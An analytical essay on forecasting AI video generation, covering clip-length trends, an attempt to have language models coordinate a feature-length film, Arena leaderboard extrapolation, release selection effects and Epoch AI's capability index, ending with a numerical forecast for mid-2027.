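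In early 2025, traders on Manifold also argued about selecting usable clips from many attempts. If only one clip in 50 were good enough for a film, a second AI could discard the other 49, and the main limit would be the cost of generating so many. At $0.10 a second, Google's 2026 price for Gemini Omni Flash, getting 900 usable eight-second clips would take 45,000 attempts and cost $36,000, which is small by film standards.

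Judging the clips is a bigger problem than the cost. For every good clip there are 49 bad ones. A judge that accepts every good clip and 1% of the bad ones would let through about one bad clip for every two good ones, so about a third of the film would still be bad.

The most detailed case for NO in spring 2026 came from a trading bot called Terminator2, which put the chance at 12% to 15%. It argued that a film needs a story that holds together for two hours, characters who behave consistently, performances and direction, and that better clips don't provide these. It also treated the closure of Sora as strong evidence for NO. The Sora argument now looks weak, because OpenAI's reasons were largely commercial and other companies' models have improved a great deal since. The argument about stories and performances has held up better.

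### From eight seconds to two hours

Veo 3 made eight-second clips in May 2025, and Seedance 2.5 made 30-second clips in July 2026. Clip length grew by a factor of 3.75 in a little over 14 months, doubling about every seven and a half months. Going from 30 seconds to 120 minutes takes another 7.9 doublings, or almost five years at the same pace. A single generation would reach only about two and a half minutes by the start of 2028, and the length of a film around the middle of 2031.

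The date depends almost entirely on which two models define the trend:

| From | To | Pace | Length at the start of 2028 | Reaches 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3, 8 seconds, May 2025 | Seedance 2.5, 30 seconds, July 2026 | Doubles every 7.5 months | 2.4 minutes | Mid-2031 |
| Seedance 2.0, 15 seconds, February 2026 | Seedance 2.5, 30 seconds, July 2026 | Doubles in just under 6 months | About 4 minutes | Spring 2030 |
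| Veo 3, 8 seconds, May 2025 | Gemini Omni Flash, 10 seconds, May 2026 | Doubles every 37 months | 14 seconds | 2055 |
| First Sora, 60 seconds, February 2024 | Seedance 2.5, 30 seconds, July 2026 | Halves every 29 months | 20 seconds | Never |

The forecast in the last row is absurd, but it uses the same calculation as the first. OpenAI's one-minute clips were selected examples from a model it hadn't released, while the other rows use the limits of products that customers could buy, so it is reasonable to leave Sora out. Sora still shows that OpenAI could make one-minute clips more than two years before ByteDance sold 30-second ones. Companies set product limits partly on the basis of cost and reliability, and those decisions don't follow a steady curve.

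A change of method could also break the trend. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* describes models that generate video frame by frame, so each step handles only a small part of the clip. Tianwei Yin, who helped develop one of them, expects five-minute generations within about a year and hour-long ones soon after. If he is right, all the dates in the table are too late.

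A two-hour film can be made from short clips. Films consist of hundreds or thousands of separate shots, most only a few seconds long, and 30 seconds is already more than enough for nearly all of them.

### Assembling a film from clips

A trader described the alternative in May 2025:

1. A language model turns the prompt into a synopsis, then into scenes, a script and a list of shots.
2. An image model draws the first frame of each shot, keeping the characters the same.
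3. A video model animates each frame and adds sound.
4. A program joins the shots.

A serious attempt also needs a model to watch the results and redo the bad shots. Alexander sketched a cruder version in February 2024, with a 100-point outline and one minute of Sora video for each point. He thought it needed "incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough", which suggests he would accept a film assembled from separate clips.

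By July 2026, someone had tried to generate a full-length film with AI. The post *can an llm make a feature length movie on its own*, written by the maker of a small YouTube channel on the forum LessWrong, describes the attempt. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, coordinated eleven other models to adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. They generated 6,358 clips and used 849 of them in a 108-minute film. At $0.10 a second, all the footage would have cost $5,146.

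The filmmaker calls the result a failure. Claude could work unattended for hours, fixing software bugs and rewriting the storyboard, but it judged duration poorly. Its first storyboard ran to 49 minutes, and a second language model found no problem with the length. Claude also put several actions and a conversation into eight-second shots. Shots that failed once were much more likely to fail again, which makes it less likely that repeated attempts will produce a good version of every shot.

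The film didn't come from a single prompt either. After watching each cut, the filmmaker typically wrote about 400 lines of corrections. The models fixed the big problems and then stopped, leaving some of the reported errors in place several cuts later. The filmmaker expects all of these problems to be solved by the end of 2027, just before the market's deadline. Someone replying to the post expects it to take two years for films to stop being "obviously silly", which would be after the deadline.

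Most of the footage came from versions of Veo 3.1, which was no longer among the best video models. Seedance 2.5 or Kling 4.0 would probably have produced better shots, but they wouldn't have corrected the storyboard.

### What existed by late 2026

In the autumn, general-purpose models made short films with much less help. 量子位's *马斯克激情转发！Opus 5.5代码直出音乐MV火了* (2026) reports that a blogger talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for five minutes, then left it alone for 12 hours while it made a music video of 2 minutes and 21 seconds. The blogger supplied the song and an existing video as a reference. DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了* describes a dystopian short film with consistent characters and style, which also took five minutes of conversation and 12 hours of work.

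Neither film depended on a video-generation model. For the dystopian film, Opus 5.5 wrote the instructions for an image generator, Midjourney, and then wrote code that determined how each frame should look. A person can change one shot by editing a few lines instead of generating it again with unpredictable results. In November, 凤凰网's *Claude新模型疑似曝光* (2026) reported a 65-second animation in a hand-drawn style that a Claude model, apparently an unreleased one, had made entirely from code. This method suits animation, diagrams and music videos, but a scene of two actors arguing in a kitchen would be much harder to write as code.

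OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in one respect. According to DoNews, it researched, scripted and edited a finished YouTube video about its own release from one open-ended instruction, and generated the narration, presenter and music.

The widely shared examples are probably among the best. In *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do*, Karo, MacLellan and colleagues (2026) had writers give the model the same vague prompt for a video about their own publications. Scores from the 21 writers who rated the result ranged from 0 to 10, with a median of 6. Karo concluded that one such prompt often produces a decent first draft but rarely a finished video.

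Longer films still took a lot of human work. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film in which AI generated every image, opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) reports that it used human voices and music, and that a crew of about 31 worked 60-hour weeks over a year. The film consists of separate vignettes, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Separate vignettes are easier to keep consistent than one continuous story.

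One person can make a film with less. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that the director of a short film called *Catacombs* generated those shots over 242 hours. One man wrote, directed and scored the two-and-a-half-hour *Odysseus: The Fall* almost alone, but *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie...* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes sharp criticism of its quality. By December 2026, AI systems had made films of a couple of minutes nearly unaided, and people had used AI to make full-length ones. With about 13 months left in the market, none of these examples was both full-length and unaided, let alone comparable to a studio production.

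### What clip tests leave out

A viewer of the Hodgson film found its scenes "usually physically plausible" but the continuity between cuts "almost nonexistent". A video model could therefore win Arena's votes on single clips and still make a bad film. Even the multi-shot test by Zeng and colleagues covers only 15 seconds.

**Continuity** gets harder as the number of shots grows. In one scene of the Hodgson film, a man drops a bottle and then eats the glass, which has turned into a cookie. A film of 849 clips has 848 joins. If 1% of the joins had a visible mistake, viewers would see about eight, which many would forgive. At 10%, they would see about 85. We can't tell from a model's Elo rating which rate is more likely.

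**Acting** also depends on earlier scenes. A clip test can check whether a woman looks frightened and whether her lips match her words, but not whether she should be frightened, given what she learned 20 minutes earlier, or whether her voice has stayed the same since then.

**Editing** follows conventions that film-makers seldom write down, such as how to show viewers where to look. In 2025, one Manifold trader thought AI models weren't close to applying these conventions. A year later, characters in the Hodgson film faced away from the waterfall they were supposed to be admiring. The language model also wrote 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage, a mistake that can be found only by comparing the two.

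These failures come largely from the models that plan and check the film, so a better video model would remove only some of them. Opus 5.5 can't watch video, according to DoNews. A more useful test for this forecast would be a ten-minute film made from one prompt, with nobody choosing or correcting shots. At eight seconds a shot, the film would have about 75 shots, enough for viewers to count continuity errors and say whether they could follow the story.

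## What gains over a few months can and cannot predict

Upgrades a few months apart have brought gains ranging from very large to none. Intervals in this table are in days unless marked otherwise. "Available" means released to developers for Google's models and to the public for ByteDance's and OpenAI's.

| Upgrade | Announced | Available | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 to Veo 3 | 155 | 105 | 5×5 mazes, ten attempts | 64 percentage points |
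| | | | Arena, both silent | 91 rating points |
| Veo 3 to Veo 3.1 | At most 153 | At most 83 | Deng's 75 puzzles, one attempt | -12 percentage points |
| | | | Arena, both with sound | 30 rating points |
| Veo 3.1 to Gemini Omni Flash | At least 211 | At least 253 | Drawings of a rolling ball, one attempt | 15 percentage points |
| | | | Arena | 147 rating points |
| Gemini Omni Flash to 1.1 | 100 | 58 | Arena | 3 rating points |
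| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to 1.2 | At most 69 | At most 69 | Arena | 27 rating points |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro to 2.0 | 47 to 56 | 47 to 56 | Arena | 199 to 223 rating points |
| | | | ByteDance's experts, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.86 |
| Seedance 2.0 to 2.5 | 133 to 142 | 171 to 180 | Arena | 7 rating points |
| Sora to Sora 2 | 19 to 20 months | 295 | Arena, sound added | 271 rating points |

Some intervals are limits rather than exact values because the best available date for both Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is the day Arena listed each model. Arena listed Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 4 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Arena's changelog.

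### Why these gains have no average

The gains are in different units, and even two gains in percentage points can mean different things. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two tests for language models that are equally difficult overall. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on Epoch's scale of general capability for WeirdML, but about 13 for ARC-AGI. A forecaster who averaged percentage gains would treat the two rises as equal.

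Converting gains to one scale doesn't make them comparable. Veo 2 solved 14% of the small mazes (odds of 0.16 to 1), and Veo 3 solved 78% (3.5 to 1). The odds rose about 22-fold, which would be 535 points on the Elo scale. In Arena's votes, the same upgrade gained 91 points. Both numbers come from the same formula, but the first measures maze solving and the second measures which videos people prefer. The forum essay *General capability* makes a similar objection, that Elo ratings give a real scale for the chance of winning but don't translate into anything else.

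It is easy to average rates of improvement incorrectly, even on the same leaderboard. On Arena's December figures, Seedance gained 121 to 144 points a month between 1.5 Pro and 2.0, then about 1 point a month between 2.0 and 2.5. The simple average of those rates is 61 to 73 points a month, but Seedance actually gained 230 points over 227 days, or 31 a month. The simple average is too high because it gives the first two months the same weight as the six months that followed.

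### Four lines through Arena's top rating

The top rating on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard is at least measured in one unit, on a scale that barely moved during 2026. The top rating was 1370 in Arena's table of 12 January, 1381 on 6 March, 1457 on 12 May and 1541 on 1 December. A forecaster could have drawn a straight line through any two of the first three figures and extended it to December.

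The line through January and March rises 11 points in 53 days, or 0.21 a day. Extending it another 270 days, to 1 December, adds 56 points to the March rating and gives a prediction of 1437. The other rows use the same method. The last one uses the June rating of 1527 that Agentpedia copied from Arena.

| Line through | Gain | Days | Points per day | Days left | Prediction for 1 December | Error |
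|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January and 6 March | 11 | 53 | 0.21 | 270 | 1437 | 104 too low |
| 6 March and 12 May | 76 | 67 | 1.13 | 203 | 1687 | 146 too high |
| 12 January and 12 May | 87 | 120 | 0.73 | 203 | 1604 | 63 too high |
| 12 May and 10 June | 70 | 29 | 2.41 | 174 | 1947 | 406 too high |

A forecaster who assumed no further progress after May would have predicted 1457 and been off by 84 points. Extending a line through the January and May scores gave a smaller error, but extending one through the most recent scores, from March and May, gave the largest error of the three.

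The lines fail mostly because the top rating hardly changes until a better model arrives, then jumps. Of the 160 points gained between March and December, 146 came in two jumps, one with Seedance 2.0 and one with Gemini Omni Flash. A line based on a short window that contains a jump projects similar jumps at the same pace, while a line based on a window without one projects no jumps at all.

Measurement error also makes the forecast unreliable. The January and March ratings had errors of ±17 and ±16, and extending the line between them to six times its original length magnifies those errors. Even if progress had been perfectly steady, the forecast of 1437 would have had an error of about ±130. That range includes the actual rating, but it also includes a rating 70 points below March's.

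Extrapolating from very short windows gives absurd results. The top rating was 1379 on 21 January and 1370 on 27 January. A line through the ratings on 12 and 21 January predicts 1693 for December, while a line through those on 21 and 27 January predicts 908, which would be worse than any model on the leaderboard.

A longer window contains more jumps, so each one affects the average less. From Veo 2's announcement in December 2024 to Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash's listing in November 2026, Google's best rating rose by 375 points, or about 17 a month. Without the 84 points that came from adding sound, it rose by about 13 a month. This longer-run rate is a better starting point for a forecast than any line in the table, though it still depends on only a few large upgrades.

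### More data, and findings that expire

Frequent releases give a forecaster more data. Arena's changelog and Releasebot's copy of it together show at least ten additions to the text-to-video leaderboard between 29 May and 30 November 2026, about one every three weeks. Seven of the ten were still behind the leaders in December. Those seven mainly show how fast other companies were catching up, so the ten additions aren't ten independent measurements of how fast the best models improve.

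The bigger benefit of frequent releases is that forecasting mistakes show up early. The forecaster who drew the steep line through March and May would have predicted a rating of 1490 for 10 June. The actual rating was 1527, so the forecast looked too cautious. For 27 August the line predicted 1578, but Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, which joined that day, rated only 1514 in December. The forecaster would have had three months to lower the prediction, whereas with one release a year there would have been nothing to check it against.

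Frequent releases also mean that evidence of what video models can't do may soon be out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that AI systems now take months to saturate tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Research takes time to write up, so the model a study describes may be old by the time anyone reads it.

Wiedemer and colleagues published their comparison of Veo 2 and Veo 3 in September 2025. Arena listed Veo 3.1 on 20 October, less than four weeks after the last date in their references. When VGI-Bench appeared in August 2026, ByteDance had already released Seedance 2.5, but He and colleagues had tested Seedance 2.0. They also tested Veo 3.1, although developers had been able to use Gemini Omni Flash since the end of June. They did include MiniMax H3, which joined Arena only on 3 August, so a team with an automatic scoring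 system can add a new model quickly.

How much the delay matters depends on how much the missed version improved on the one tested. Seedance 2.5 performed similarly to 2.0 in most outside tests, so He and colleagues' result for ByteDance is probably still roughly right. Their result for Google may be badly out of date. Nobody could have told from the version numbers which result was more likely to be out of date.

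A failure is therefore best read as a result for one version at one time, with one set of prompts and a certain number of attempts. A success stays informative for longer, because once a model has solved a maze, we know that video models can do it. But the next release won't necessarily fix a given failure. Veo 3.1 did no better than Veo 3 on Deng's puzzles, and the best models in the dancing test still couldn't do a named dance a year after reporters first tried.

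### Is general visual ability coming soon?

Like Wiedemer and colleagues, Stanford HAI thinks video models may be following language models towards general ability, on what it calls a "familiar trajectory".

The argument rests on a comparison with language models as well as on speed. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has finished its basic training but hasn't yet been taught to follow instructions. That second stage, called post-training, turned language models from systems that continued text into ones that answered questions. If video models haven't had the equivalent for visual tasks, they may be able to improve a lot without getting bigger. A developer could have the model generate many attempts, check them with a program, and train the model on the ones that worked.

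Sceptics can reply that two versions and seven tasks chosen by the researchers are too little evidence. Going from "2" to "3" also doesn't mean a fixed amount of progress, because companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. ByteDance raised its version number by 0.5 both for a gain of about 200 points and for a gain of 7.

The disagreement depends largely on whether post-training on some tasks improves performance on others. The best evidence comes from He and colleagues, who tested Wan 2.2 and two other open models before and after the same extra training on synthetic puzzles. They also sorted their own tasks by how closely each resembled those puzzles.

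| Model | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on partly similar tasks | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 40.5 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Wan 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.2 | -3.6 |
| LTX-2.3 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

Only a little of the training carried over, and Wan 2.1 got worse at unfamiliar tasks. Wan 2.2's score on tasks that depend on the order of events fell from 37.0 to 25.8. So post-training can quickly improve the skills a company trains for, while general ability seems to improve more slowly. But these are small open models trained on abstract puzzles. A larger model trained on varied, realistic tasks might generalise better, as language models did.

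The breadth of Veo 3's gains favours the optimists, but a large gain over five months isn't enough to predict when video models will reach general visual ability. That forecast would require testing several more versions on the same tasks and seeing scores rise on most of them, including tasks the developer had no reason to train for.

### Developers choose what to release and what to advertise

The public sees only the versions that companies release, and a company has good reason to wait until a new version is noticeably better. This can make a typical step in development look much larger than it is.

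Suppose a company finishes a new candidate model every month. The candidates are on average 20 points better than the current product, with a standard deviation of 40, and the company releases only those that are at least 30 points better. About two in five candidates would pass, and those would be 59 points better on average. Treating 59 points as the normal result of a month's work would overestimate progress almost threefold. Dividing the total gain by all the time, including months without a release, would give the correct rate of about 23 points a month.

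In practice, the filter is looser than this. Google released Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with a gain of 3 points, and Kling 2.6 Pro scored 2 points lower on Arena than Kling 2.5 Turbo. Companies also release a model because it is cheaper, is easier to control, or can make longer clips.

Developers have even more freedom in choosing which results to advertise. Kling AI (2025) announced on 2 October 2025 that Kling 2.5 Turbo had taken first place on Artificial Analysis less than a week after its release, ahead of models including Veo 3. On Arena the following March, Kling 2.5 Turbo was about 36 points behind Veo 3, even when Veo 3 was judged without sound. Both rankings may have been correct for their own voters and prompts, but a forecaster who collects gains from press releases will get a sample biased toward flattering results.

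Researchers and journalists also select for large jumps, which make better subjects than small ones. The step from Veo 2 to Veo 3 became famous partly because it was large. Nobody picked the next step for its size, so it would be surprising if it were just as big.

Training on data from a leaderboard can also help a company's models do well on it. According to Stanford HAI, a 2025 analysis of Arena's chatbot rankings by Singh and colleagues found that companies had unequal access to Arena's data, and that training on more of it improved results on tests derived from Arena. If this also happens with video, part of a model's gain reflects what its developer has learned about Arena's voters.

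### Where the gains come from

Forecasting would be easier if developers explained what produced their gains, because a company can repeat some kinds of improvement every year but can make others, such as adding sound, only once.

Outsiders know much less about the other causes. Seedance 2.0's larger size and new architecture suggest that more computation and a better design both helped. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the model makes several shots and the cuts between them in one pass, which helps keep characters consistent. Neither that report nor ByteDance gives each change's share of the gain. Training data probably matters too, but the effect of green-screen footage on Veo 3 is only a guess. Some gains may also come from prompt rewriters.

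For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a rough separation between computation and everything else. They assumed that capability follows

C = k ln F + b

where F is the amount of computation used in training, k is the benefit of adding more, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in computation. The average was 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

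On those figures, better methods and data would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year with no extra computation, which is a little over half of the actual rise of 0.55. The estimate is very uncertain, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending mainly on which Llama family is used.

Outsiders can't tell whether Seedance 2.0's jump came from a much larger training run, which ByteDance might not be able to afford again soon, or from a better method that it could keep improving. To separate these causes for video models, they would need to know how much computation went into training several versions, and they would need several models of different sizes trained with the same method.

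### How Epoch AI builds a trend from many tests

Epoch AI deals with saturating tests by combining them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index covers mainly language models, but the method could work for video. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of tests at 41. For each model and test, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(-α(C - D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model behind Arena's ratings, with a test in place of the opponent.

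Old and new models can be compared even if they were never run on the same tests. Suppose an old model was run only on easy tests and a new one only on hard tests. If a third model was run on both, its scores would show how much harder the hard tests are, which puts the old and new models on one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 tests this way, using 1,324 scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

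The scale is arbitrary, as on Arena. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to judge how good a model is from scores near zero or 100%.

Ho and colleagues fitted a line through the models that set a new record when they came out. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale of their original paper, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, an error of about a fifth. Arena's top rating rose by 11 points from January to March 2026, with an error of ±23 points, about twice the gain.

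Even this trend was slightly too low for the following year when Ho and colleagues extended it from September 2024, using only the data available by then. They chose that date as a hard case. The forecast fell short because developers had started to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In the full data, the pace roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

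In simulations, the method usually took two or three months to detect a doubling in the speed of improvement, but it also raised an alarm 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed. Video has fewer models and noisier tests, so a forecaster who sees a sudden acceleration in a few months of video results should be even more doubtful.

A comparable index for video would need:

- **Tests that overlap.** Researchers have run Veo 3.1 on at least five tests of visual reasoning. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is in none of them. Each new model would have to take at least four tests that earlier models had also taken.
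- **Scores in the useful range.** The dancing test, where every model scored zero, would add nothing yet. VGI-Bench's main scores, from 19 to 51, would work well.
- **The same conditions for every version.** These include the number of attempts, clip length, sound and prompt rewriting. Epoch AI lists like-for-like testing as something its own index still needs to improve.
- **Stored clips.** Companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with Sora. With saved clips, voters could compare a 2027 model with Veo 3.1, and the share of votes it won would fit into Epoch's formula like any other score.

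Cost is a modest obstacle to running the benchmark. Running all 810 VGI-Bench problems once would cost about $2,600 with Veo 3.1, at $3.20 a clip, and about $570 with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, at $0.70 a clip.

One number may not be enough to describe a video model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, replaces the single capability score with four. Video probably needs at least two, because Veo 3.1 improved on Veo 3 with voters but not on puzzles. A single index would average those results and hide the difference.

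### A forecast for mid-2027

Until such an index exists, Arena's votes are the best basis for a numerical forecast. The forecast should predict only what those votes measure, and it should include every company's models, since any one developer may leave the market.

The forecast is for the top-rated model's lead over Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in Arena's first text-to-video table on or after 30 June 2027. Both ratings come from the same table, so the lead doesn't change if all ratings shift by the same amount. If Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is still first, the lead is zero.

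Four earlier periods of about six or seven months suggest what to expect. The first two use Google's best model as a proxy for the leader.

| Period | Gain in the top rating |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to July 2025 | 91, leaving out the effect of sound |
| May to December 2025 | 30 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 141 |
| May to December 2026 | 84 |

The average gain is 87 points. The central forecast should be a little lower, perhaps 70, because the top rating has risen by only 14 points since June. The range has to cover both another half-year without a jump and a half-year with two jumps.

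| Chance that the lead is smaller | Lead in points | Expected share of votes against Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 52% |
| 25% | 40 | 56% |
| 50% | 70 | 60% |
| 75% | 105 | 65% |
| 90% | 150 | 70% |

If Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash keeps its rating of 1541, the middle forecast for the top rating is about 1611, with an 80% range of 1556 to 1691. Both the middle forecast and the range are judgments informed by four overlapping periods, so those periods can't also be used to test them. The forecast doesn't cover performance on mazes or whether anyone will have made a good film from one prompt.

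Several events should change it before June:

- **A new leader.** Once a new model has at least 5,000 votes, its lead should replace zero as the starting point, and the middle forecast becomes that lead plus 10 points for each remaining month. Early ratings deserve caution. Gemini Omni Flash lost 16 points after its first weeks, and Kling 4.0 had been on the leaderboard for one day when Arena rated it 1505.
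- **No new leader by the end of March.** The middle forecast should fall to about 30 points and the upper end of the range to about 100, since there would be time for one large jump but probably not two.
- **A change in the voting.** Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Veo 3.1 by 177 points in December. If that gap moves by more than 30 points although neither model has changed, Arena's voters or prompts probably have, and the forecast needs a new baseline.
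- **The reference model disappears.** If Arena drops Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the lead over Veo 3.1 minus 177 points can take its place.
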